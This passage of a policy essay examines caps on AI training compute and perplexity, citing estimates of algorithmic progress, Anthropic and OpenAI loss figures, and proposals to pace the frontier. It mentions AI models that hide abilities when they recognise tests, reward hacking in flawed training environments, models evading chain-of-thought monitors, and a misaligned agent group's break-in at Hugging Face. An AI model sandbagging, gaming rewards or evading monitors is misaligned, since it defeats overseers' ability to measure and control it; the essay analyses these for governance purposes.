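A cap can also stop working long before it expires, because developers find ways to build more capable models within it. Researchers have started to measure how fast this happens for caps on training compute and for a newer kind of cap on how well a model predicts text.

### What a fixed amount of compute buys

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods, model design or data that let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. The research group Epoch AI compares leading models' capabilities with their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which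 is nearly a threefold fall each year. The halving time could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would mean a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years C FLOP achieves what took C × gᵗ FLOP at the start. With a threefold annual fall, 10²⁵ FLOP achieves after three years what first took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how low a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to be after those three years to exclude equally capable models.

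| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁵ FLOP is worth after three years | Cap that keeps out the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Fivefold | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²² |

Limits on chips loosen in the same way. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, because those chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, then after three years a model that had required 10²⁴ FLOP would require 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 67 days.

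Recent disclosures suggest that thresholds have already loosened considerably. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, and many with far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, but at threefold progress a year, this tenfold cut would offset only about two years of progress.

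In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argues that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on a company's total compute might therefore loosen less than a cap on each run, since it would also slow the experiments that produce algorithmic progress.

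### Substitutes for training compute

Developers can also get around a cap on training compute by using more compute after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and usually does better when it writes more of them. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in January 2025 that lawmakers were assuming bigger pretraining runs would drive progress just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

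The developer pays for run-time compute on every task, so if an answer costs one cent, a hundred times as much reasoning raises the cost to a dollar. Reinforcement learning costs more up front, but the benefit lasts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two using OpenAI's results and found that matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

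Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a hundredfold increase about doubles the total, but a 10,000-fold increase multiplies it by about 100. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning. That would make a cap on the compute used to run AI systems, like the one Aguirre proposes, more important than it looks today.

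Other kinds of post-training take much less compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. If a fivefold gain came on top of 27-fold algorithmic progress, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to one of 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP without those gains, though the two estimates may count some of the same improvements.

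Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The version trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47% on a difficult mathematics competition, while the one trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. A cap on new training therefore limits capabilities less if people can still use larger models from before the cap, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

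A developer can also split one training run among many sites. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Even between continents, slow connections wasted only about 17% of the computing time. At that efficiency, 100 groups with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. But INTELLECT-1 never used more than 14 sites at once, and sites training a larger model have to exchange more data.

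### Limiting loss instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting something closer to ability itself. During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a held-out text of N tokens, which the model did not see in training,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss, so capping a model's ability means setting a minimum loss.

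*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the first published perplexity figures for OpenAI's models, measured on code from the company's own codebase. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these figures are logarithms of perplexity, or loss.

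The measure summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements", but Pachocki doesn't set the first limit.

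There may not be much time to choose a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate and about two and a half months at the new one. Anyone who had used the old trend to set a limit would have greatly overestimated how long it would last.

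The acceleration could be partly a measurement error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

Figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If one splits the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 75, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters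 instead of tokens solves this problem if everyone uses the same text.

### The call to slow down

Two months before Pachocki's proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. By "pacing", Amodei means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders checking the results, rather than halting training. The plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian ones.

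Altman and Brockman adopted Pachocki's measure in their November essay, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But as Constantin noted, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

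### Gains at the same loss

Kaplan supports pacing and replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit. For one thing, it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 reported them. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

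| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so an OpenAI figure can't be compared with an Anthropic one. Among OpenAI's models, a rule against a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of that period's progress, including reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned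 to reinforcement learning and reasoning.

Loss and capability have moved together more closely in 2026. From Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's strongest internal model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4). Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates a lower limit on what it can do, not an upper limit.

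### Ivanov's estimate

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would let through. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear equation,

ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date,

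where the base model is the model before post-training. The coefficient c shows how much better models became each year at the same perplexity. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

If these rates continued under a cap, models would gain about 21 points in three years instead of 40. The open-weight frontier now gains 21 points in about 19 months. Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but that this could still be worth doing.

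The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also calculated perplexity on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the choice of text made little difference. This partly answers critics who worried that OpenAI had measured only code, which recent models see more of in training.

The analysis covers only 19 models, and newer ones tend to have both lower perplexity and better post-training, so the two effects are hard to separate. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine. Restricting the analysis to one laboratory's models could change the result more, though it stayed within the margin of error.

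Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or to a world with a cap. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into post-training, so more progress would continue despite the cap. On the other hand, some open-weight developers may have trained on the outputs of stronger models, and a cap would slow progress in those models too. Anthropic's figures suggest that models can improve faster at a fixed loss than Ivanov found. Across the three Claude Sonnet models in the table, scores rose 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss, or about 16 a year, more than twice Ivanov's rate. Developers were first scaling up reinforcement learning at the time, so gains this fast may not happen again.

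### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more broadly, as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A cap on perplexity would give developers a reason to make perplexity look worse without making their models less capable.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Ivanov, Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. The model would pass any perplexity cap, yet it could do almost anything that doesn't require the letter.

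A developer could do this less obviously. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion. The loss on such a token is ln(10⁹), or 20.7, which raises the average by about 0.02. A model with a true loss of 0.732 would then have a measured loss of about 0.753, enough to comply with a limit of 0.75.

Kaplan describes changes that would be harder to recognise as cheating. A developer could alter how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other objectives, or switch to a method that doesn't predict one token at a time. Reinforcement learning could then restore the model's full capabilities. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell what counts as gaming, because a developer may have good reasons to train on a different objective.

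Such tricks would cost a developer very little revenue, since customers pay for what a model can do and not for its pretraining loss. By contrast, a chemical company that stays just under a threshold at least holds slightly less of the chemical. Kaplan argues that an index such as ECI is harder to game, because a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about the results. This seems right for developers, but a model that recognises a test might hide some of its abilities, which would lower its score without affecting what customers get.

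### Whether a cap would make training riskier

Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would also lead developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, and perhaps even to move ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one of them is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of the task. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

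As evidence, Kaplan gives scores from automated alignment tests of four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that a stronger pretrained model learns more general lessons from alignment training. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't test the main claim directly, which would require comparing equally capable models, some with more pretraining and others with more reinforcement learning.

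Stronger pretraining carries a risk too. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was also somewhat harder to follow, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that stronger pretraining also produces stronger monitors, and he considers capping only pretraining the greater danger. Nobody has yet measured the two risks against each other.

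### Keeping a limit tight

The simplest remedy is to lower the limit on a schedule. A compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could fall threefold a year, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. This works only if the schedule matches the rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability fell only twofold a year, the cap would be more than three times too strict by the third year, and if it fell fivefold, more than four times too loose. A falling cap also affects more companies each year, including those that train harmless models.

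Using several measures makes a limit harder to get around. In the earlier example, a rule that applied to any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track the share of the work of developing new models that AI does. However, more measures give developers more to dispute, and somebody must decide what to do when the measures conflict.

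A time limit avoids some of these measurement problems. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic promises to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The company also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that 14 days is far too short, because the waits would add up to only 12 weeks if self-improvement needed six more generations of Claude.

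Any limit that doesn't restrict research also builds up an overhang of discoveries that developers haven't yet used. Suppose a cap holds for two years while algorithms improve threefold a year. When it ends, developers can train nine times more efficiently than when it began, so AI capabilities could jump. Anyone who stole the methods could also use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. They point out that an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that governments could lift the cap gradually. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they think a lasting slowdown would need more than limits on perplexity.

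Larsen and colleagues still support the perplexity proposal, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. The third party would need technical staff who could read the training code and data. It could also train a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden, which would expose the trick with the letter Z. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have the kind of access this requires, like the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them. They could also test models that the public can't use. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best released one, so a limit that outsiders check only at release would miss the most capable systems.
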